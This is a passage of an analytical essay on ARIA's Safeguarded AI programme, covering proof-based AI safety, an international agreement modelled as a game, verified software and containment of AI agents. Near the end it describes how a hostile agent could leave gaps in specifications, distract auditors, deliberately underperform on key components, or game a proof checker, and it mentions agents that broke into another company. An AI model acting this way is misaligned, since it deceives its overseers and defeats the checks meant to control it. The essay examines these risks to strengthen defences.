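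At 10 years and 16.9 percent, the safe design is the better choice for a player who thinks the rival is at least 57 percent likely to choose it too. At 13 years and 6 percent, that likelihood has to be at least 87 percent, because cooperating gains only 0.03 over defecting. The change of opinion Dalrymple expects would therefore produce only a fragile agreement until people saw that the safe path was shorter and more profitable.

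The proof certificates are supposed to help with this. ARIA wanted the checking software to be open, so that countries could check certificates from one another's AI systems. But a certificate showing that one system is safe doesn't rule out that its owner has hidden another. More players would also make the agreement harder to trust. If there were ten others and each independently had a 95 percent chance of cooperating, there would be only about a 60 percent chance that all ten did.

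The speed of the path matters more in this model than its profits, because the safe design gives up 95 percent of AI's value only for the first T years. Even if it earned nothing during that time, the game would remain a stag hunt for T up to about 13 years. Earning 5 percent adds only about one more year. At 15 years, the safe design would have to earn about 9 percent, so a path that only just met both of Dalrymple's limits would fall slightly short of keeping the game a stag hunt.

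The assumed 50 percent chance of catastrophe from mainstream AI matters even more. Dalrymple uses it to express maximum uncertainty, not as a forecast. At the 10-year point, the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma if the players put that chance below about 34 percent. A player who thinks it is 10 percent expects a payoff of 0.89 from defecting against a cooperative rival and only 0.66 from cooperating. Many heads of AI companies and governments probably think the risk is lower than 50 percent, and cheaper safety guarantees alone wouldn't persuade them to wait.

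The other is the discount rate. If governments discounted the future by 1 percent a year, as some economists recommend for very long-term decisions, even the case of 30 years and 3 percent would be a stag hunt, with payoffs of 0.74 for cooperating and 0.51 for defecting. At 10 years, the players would need to put the chance of catastrophe at only about 9 percent for the game to be a stag hunt. Dalrymple points out that people increasingly accept low discount rates for climate policy. Companies that have to repay investors are less likely to use them, so a government might want to wait when the companies it regulates do not.

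### Whether a proof can cover the physical world

The game assumes that the safe design has only a 0.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which depends on the guarantees being sound. Andrew Dickson argued in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, so they guarantee something about the real world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. He thought the AI threats that worry people most involve systems, such as the human body, that nobody can describe accurately enough.

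Dalrymple used to make a similar objection himself. He wrote under his 2022 post that he had since come to think people could make good enough models of the world, even though no model matches it exactly. Engineers already work this way when they design bridges, using a simple model of the steel and a margin that covers what the model leaves out. Dalrymple's version of the margin is to prove safety for a large set of possible worlds at once, which should include one close to the real world.

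If this set is too small, reality may fall outside it, and if it is too large, it will include worlds in which even a good controller fails, so no proof will be possible. A reader who tried to summarise the 2022 plan thought its key hope was that the set could be wide enough to contain a world in which any trick by a hostile AI is visible, but narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. The reader thought that if this could work, people should be able to see it working in a much smaller example.

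The controller's designers can also prepare for errors in the model. While the controller runs, a monitor can compare grid measurements with the proof's assumptions and raise an alarm if they disagree. The backup controller, whose guarantees cover a wider range of situations, can then take over. This would catch a gradual change, such as thousands of new solar panels that nobody recorded. It helps less against an attacker who falsifies the measurements or a failure that is too fast for the backup.

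In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and co-authors including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark (2024) extended the case to a family of methods. Each method has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and his colleagues argue that people need such methods because the main alternatives are inadequate. Critics can accept that the methods are needed and still doubt that they will work in time.

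The strength of the guarantees also varies across the family. The paper ranks verification methods by level, and Dalrymple revised his thesis during 2024 to accept some that fall short of full proof. Developers could use estimates that provably approach the right answer given enough computing time, provided they also search deliberately for the worst case. Such an estimate can still be wrong after any particular run. That may be acceptable on a power grid that people already know how to restart, but it is much weaker protection against a superintelligence.

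An AI that searches for a policy may exploit mistakes in the world model, just as Bengio's agent may exploit wrong harm estimates. The reader who summarised the 2022 plan listed this as an obvious objection. If the grid model wrongly assumed that one transformer never overheats, the most profitable controller might be one that overloads it, and the proof would still succeed. Dalrymple thought holes in well-established science would be rare enough for scientists to patch, but he called this an intuition. A model of a whole country's grid contains thousands of assumptions that no scientist has tested nearly as carefully as the laws of physics.

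The choice of applications makes the problem smaller, because Dalrymple wanted early demonstrations in fields that scientists already understand, where measurements are easy to get and small errors don't grow quickly. A power grid mostly fits these conditions, since its physics is well known and the difficulty comes from how many parts it has. Dickson's objection is much weaker there than in biology.

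Defending humanity against rogue AI needs more than such fields. Software is the easiest part, because a proof about a program depends only on the computer working as described. A proof that a factory will make an antibody correctly needs a good model of living cells. The hardest attacks to cover would be those that work through people, such as blackmail, propaganda or bribery, because nobody has a mathematical model of how people respond to a persuasive AI. Dalrymple warned that AI in the middle period might be too persuasive for people to talk to. A defence may not need to model every attack, since a power station with faultless software resists hackers whatever their motives, but an employee whom the attackers had won over could still let them in.

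### Deciding what counts as safe

Even with a perfect world model, a proof only shows that the controller does what the specification requires. Suppose the specification defines a power cut as harmful only if it lasts an hour or more. A controller could save money by cutting off the same poor district for 59 minutes every evening and still have a valid proof of safety.

Another objection under the davidad post was that people don't have formal definitions of what they want in their heads, and are bad at judging even a few hundred lines of formal statements. Since they would have to rely on their ordinary judgment to decide whether a specification was good, the critic asked why they shouldn't apply that judgment directly to the AI's plans.

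Dalrymple replied that ordinary judgment is inconsistent, varying between people and in the same person from day to day. He wanted a short list of clear prohibitions and a minimum of good things for everyone, not a full account of what people value. He pointed out that laws, which also draw clear lines, have greatly reduced the harm people do to one another. For the reading problem, he proposed dividing the work among many people, and said that at Google at least three people have reviewed every one of several billion lines of code.

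Laws may be a less encouraging example than Dalrymple suggests. They work partly because judges can interpret them when somebody finds a loophole, and a proof checker has no such discretion. Lawmakers can also amend a law after the first abuse, which would be too late if the abuse were a catastrophe. He proposes looking for loopholes in advance. Language models can predict fairly well how people would react to a description of events, so developers could ask an AI to search for futures that meet the specification but that people would find distressing. This search would probably find the 59-minute power cuts, but it would be less likely to find a harm that neither people nor the language model had thought of.

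The people who write the specification also decide whose harm counts, and malicious ones could specify an attack. Dalrymple acknowledged that success would make accidents less likely but misuse of AI easier. ARIA therefore planned to keep the theory and checking software public but put the machine learning into one highly secure British organisation, whose board would be allowed to release only work that was clearly good for humanity. Social scientists would develop ways for the people affected to agree on acceptable risks. ARIA has since cancelled the machine learning part "as part of a strategic pivot", according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page.

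## Safeguarded AI since 2025: verified software and resilience

ARIA set aside £18 million for a high-security nonprofit that would adapt frontier models to build the gatekeeper in Dalrymple's 2024 plan. It paid a first group of teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, but on 28 November 2025 it announced that it would not make the award.

Dalrymple gave his reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought AI companies would soon supply many of the abilities the award was meant to fund. When he told colleagues that ARIA would probably reject all the applicants, its chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for writing and checking proofs.

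In 2026 it also cancelled its planned call for grid controllers and other physical applications. Dalrymple had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI more safely through a gatekeeper than through a general chat service. According to ARIA's programme page, fast progress had since disproved the assumption that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available. Projects that had already started could finish. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. New money for applications went to cybersecurity.

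Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, replaced him as director and published a new thesis in May 2026.

### A plan without an agreement

Ammann writes in her thesis that timely international consensus on gatekeepers "has become less likely", so she aims to strengthen societal resilience instead. She does not explain why consensus has become less likely.

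| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the powerful AI | A secure nonprofit that adapts frontier models | AI companies, through their ordinary models |
| What people prove safe | Controllers for particular jobs, such as balancing a grid | Security software first, then physical systems |
| How success spreads | Demonstrations lead to a worldwide scientific consensus | Operators adopt the software, and others build on open tools |
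| What rival countries must do | Agree to use frontier AI only with safety guarantees | Nothing |
| What happens to superhuman agents | People release them once defences are good enough | Ammann gives no plan for them |
| When the danger ends | In less than 15 years, at that same point | Ammann names no end point |

The 2024 plan had a demanding end condition. The 2026 thesis replaces it with a general hope that the work will become "a stepping stone" towards resilient and flourishing futures. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme closes at the end of 2027. Her plan is therefore neither an end state nor a bridge to a particular later system. It comes closest to the third possibility, a world that can withstand agents nobody has made trustworthy, but she doesn't say how strong that world would have to be.

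The new plan is much easier to start. In Dalrymple's game, a government that was the only one to choose the safe design would almost certainly lose the race. Under the new plan, no government has to slow its AI industry, and a water company that installs better security software benefits whatever its rivals do.

But the agreement was supposed to delay superintelligence until people had built the defences, which better software doesn't do. Without it, they have to finish in roughly half the ten to thirteen years that Dalrymple expected, or live for a time with AI that they can neither contain nor withstand. The shorter time partly explains the move to cybersecurity, where Dalrymple expected results sooner than in physical systems.

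Some of the old ambition survives in a weaker form. Ammann hopes that working examples will change what governments and standards bodies believe is achievable. She also wants proofs that one organisation can check without seeing another's secrets. Rival states would need such proofs if they ever agreed on limits.

### How agents would build a verified firewall

Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a firewall, a program that decides which network messages may reach a system. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. As an illustration, suppose a water company wants to protect the link between its control room and a distant pumping station.

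People first write a specification with AI's help. It might require that the firewall accept commands only over a connection where an approved device has proved its identity, and that no message, even a malformed one, can make the firewall crash or run the sender's code.

A fleet of AI agents then writes the program and the proofs together. Each agent works on its own copy, so hundreds can try different approaches without waiting for one another. A small program called the trusted checker tests each proof. The shared database accepts software only with a proof that has passed this test, and it also records failed attempts. Ammann wants to redesign these tools because existing proof software was built for people, who work far more slowly than AI agents.

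A finite proof can cover every possible attack over the network because it doesn't go through the attacks one by one. Suppose the firewall has four states (waiting, exchanging keys, connected and closed) and sorts every incoming message into one of ten kinds, including "anything else". An attacker can choose among ten billion different sequences of ten messages, and each further message multiplies that number by ten. The agents instead prove two statements:

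- When the firewall starts, it is waiting, so nobody is connected without having proved their identity.
- If nobody is connected without having proved their identity, this remains true after any of the ten kinds of message arrives in any of the four states.

The second statement has only 40 cases. Together, the two statements rule out a break-in by any sequence of messages, however long, because each message leaves the firewall in a state where the next one can't do any harm either.

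Because a wrong proof fails the check, people can use agents that fail often. If an agent finds a valid proof 27 percent of the time, ten independent attempts will produce at least one about 96 percent of the time, and the checker will identify it. The actual rate is lower because some problems are too hard for all similar agents. Repeated attempts help much less with ordinary software, because human reviewers may not be able to tell which one is right.

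This partly solves the problem that limited Conjecture's assistants, whose output people would have had to check at human speed. But it shifts the burden to writing a correct specification. Suppose the water company approves a contractor's laptop in spring and withdraws the approval in June while the laptop is connected, and the firewall leaves the connection open. Both statements are still true, because the laptop was approved and proved its identity when it connected. The specification should have required that a device still be approved while it is connected. One example target in ARIA's 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals is a verified system for managing private networks, which would have to prevent this kind of leftover access, among other attacks.

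Ammann wants tools that help people find such gaps by showing them edge cases, hidden assumptions and examples of what a specification allows. If these tools work, a small human team could direct a much larger number of agents and still have good reason to trust the result.

The checker also has to be correct. ARIA expects AI agents to look for loopholes in it, especially if companies train models by rewarding accepted proofs. ARIA therefore invites teams to verify the checker itself. Researchers have already done this for a checker with a relatively simple logic, but not for the full versions of the proof languages that most new work uses.

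Dalrymple wants companies to use the open toolkit to teach their next models formal reasoning, because a proof has to cover every case and is harder to fake than a set of passed tests. Better models would then make the toolkit more useful. The programme, which once hoped to persuade companies to hold back, would be helping them improve their models, though in a skill that favours defenders.

### What seL4 and HACMS showed

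People wrote verified software long before AI could help. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do). Its developers proved that the code behaves only as its specification allows. According to ARIA, the work took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years.

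A proof about source code also does not cover the compiler, the program that translates the code into instructions for a processor. Researchers have verified a compiler, CompCert, which took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. ARIA wants to extend proofs to the processor itself. That is hard because manufacturers usually specify a processor's behavior in hundreds of pages of sometimes ambiguous prose, so nobody can yet state exactly what a proof should show.

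The strongest evidence that verified software resists real attackers comes from HACMS, a program run from 2012 to 2017 by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Its teams built verified flight-control software for several vehicles, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. Expert red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, could not break the software, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), a letter inviting applications to ARIA's call.

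HACMS shows that the method can work outside a laboratory. It provides less evidence about how well the method would work against today's attackers, because its red teams didn't have AI that can find thousands of flaws. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive, so ARIA is describing the success of its own leader's project.

ARIA's case that AI can make this affordable rests on newer results. Its call describes a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues, who gave ordinary language models 12,504 specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in Lean, which mathematicians also use. The benchmark didn't test whether models can write the specifications, which is the part of the work ARIA expects people to do.

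In another project that Ammann mentions, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression program zlib in Lean. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. This is an achievement for software found on almost every computer, but the theorem alone is a weak security guarantee. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover malicious files that no compressor produced, which are what an attacker would send.

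ARIA's cybersecurity projects are meant to provide a harder test. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent red team that has watched the work then attacks the component for a week, and the blue team spends a final week studying the results and choosing a more ambitious target. ARIA offered £20 million and has since chosen eight projects worth £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA scheduled the first cycle to begin on 1 September 2026, which would put the first attacks in mid-October. It is still accepting applications from more blue teams.

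### Which dangers this would reduce

ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity only because of how people write software. Defenders now have to secure every way in, while an attacker needs only one. They also have to install fixes on old systems that can't easily stop running, and attackers can exploit a flaw until it is fixed. But an attack that works by sending data alone can succeed only if the program does something its designers didn't intend. If the specification rules out everything dangerous and the program provably meets it, the program has no flaw for such an attack to exploit.

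This argument matters for the end of the risk period because it doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. Most defences get weaker as attackers improve, but even a superintelligence can't find a flaw in a correctly specified program that has none. Verified software is therefore one of the best reasons to doubt that only a superintelligent agent can stop another one. A superintelligence would have to attack something the proof relies on, such as the hardware, the specification or the people who run the system.

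There are many such routes, and ARIA's call explicitly excludes several of them. The table lists the main dangers and what verified software could do about each.

| Danger | What verified software could do |
|---|---|
| An attacker enters a power or water system through a flaw in its code | Close that route, where operators install it and the specification is right |
| A rival steals an AI model over the network | Make the theft much harder, although an employee could still copy the model |
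| An attacker tricks, bribes or blackmails an employee | Limit what the employee's account can reach |
| An operator sets up a system wrongly, or a supplier delivers a component that somebody has tampered with | Little, because these usually fall outside the proof |
| An AI persuades voters or officials to give it power | Nothing |
| Somebody uses AI to design a biological weapon | Nothing to prevent the design, though it could keep hospitals running during an attack on their computers |
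| A developer's own agent misuses access that people gave it | Keep the agent within that access, but not stop it from using the access badly |

Even within cybersecurity, ARIA estimates that only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of attacks comes from purely technical break-ins, without phishing, other deception or tampering by suppliers. If verified software prevented all of these break-ins, and attackers made up half of the lost income by deceiving people instead, total losses would fall by about 17.5 percent, taking the midpoint of ARIA's range. That would still save a lot of money. The figures mostly describe criminals, though, and an AI trying to disable a country's infrastructure might choose different methods.

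Attackers could adapt to the firewall, for example by infecting the laptop of an engineer whom the water company has approved. The firewall would let the attackers' commands through because they come from an approved device. The company could limit the damage by specifying which commands each device may send, but it couldn't rule out harm from commands that the engineer needs for her job.

The programme's treatment of biological risk shows how much it has narrowed. Dalrymple's earlier list of defences included antibodies and pathogen monitors. Ammann lists epidemic modelling and vaccine supply chains as possible later uses of the tools, but ARIA has put its new applications funding into cybersecurity, so pandemic resilience would have to come from another programme.

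Incomplete adoption will also limit the benefits. ARIA favours components that operators can place in front of an old system without replacing it, and it judges projects partly on whether anyone is likely to use them. But an unprotected company may be connected to a protected one, and an AI trying to cause widespread damage could target the countries and companies that had done the least to protect themselves.

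### Containing the developers' own agents

Two of ARIA's example targets deal directly with AI agents. One is a verified runtime, the software environment an agent runs in. The agent would hold a set of digital tokens, each letting it use one tool, folder or network address. It couldn't forge a token, and it could pass only its own tokens to any helpers it created. The designers assume that somebody may already have turned the agent against its user, so the proof covers only what the agent can access.

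This kind of protection could matter in incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An agent without a token for the outside network couldn't connect to another company, whatever it was trying to do, provided that the hardware and the runtime's other assumptions held. But people buy agents to do many kinds of work. An agent that runs a company's finances needs access to its bank accounts, and a token for those accounts would allow a theft as well as an honest payment.

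The other target would ensure that every message and action an AI produces passes through a fixed series of checks. ARIA says the proof would establish that the checks are applied, not how good they are. Scientist AI's guardrail could be one of these checks, and ARIA's software would guarantee that the agent couldn't bypass it. Each would address a weakness in the other, but actions that the guardrail wrongly classified as safe would still go ahead.

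These containers are the closest part of the new programme to the 2024 gatekeeper, but without an agreement no developer has to use them. A company might adopt them to protect its customers or because a regulator required it. As with Scientist AI's guardrail, the most reckless developers may refuse, leaving other people with only their own firewalls for protection.

### Whether the models stay steerable

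Dalrymple meant to keep AI that might be hostile in a sealed box, and the 2026 plan has no equivalent. One of Ammann's open questions is "whether we should assume frontier models remain reasonably steerable through 2030", meaning that people can still get the models to do what they ask.

A proof checker alone doesn't remove this dependence, because agents help with parts of the work that it can't test. They turn people's intentions into specifications, suggest edge cases and decide what to show a small human team. An agent that wanted future access to the pumping station could leave withdrawn approvals out of the specification and then show the auditors fifty difficult cases about something else, and every proof would still be valid. A hostile agent could also work badly on the most important components, and people might conclude that those components were too hard to verify.

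ARIA has some protection against this. It requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so outsiders can look for gaps, and the red team attacks the finished system without relying on the proof. Teams could also have one company's model audit specifications that another company's model helped to write. These measures work best against agents that are careless or have crude plans. They offer less assurance against agents that are better than the red team at finding gaps and have a reason not to report them.

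The programme therefore relies partly on the companies succeeding at alignment, which the 2024 design was meant to make unnecessary. If models stay steerable until 2030, people will have about four years to verify as much critical software as they can with AI help they can mostly trust. If models stop being steerable sooner, the existing proofs will remain valid, but anyone who wants more proofs will have to write the specifications without AI or, as Dalrymple originally planned, find a way to get useful help from an AI that may be hostile.
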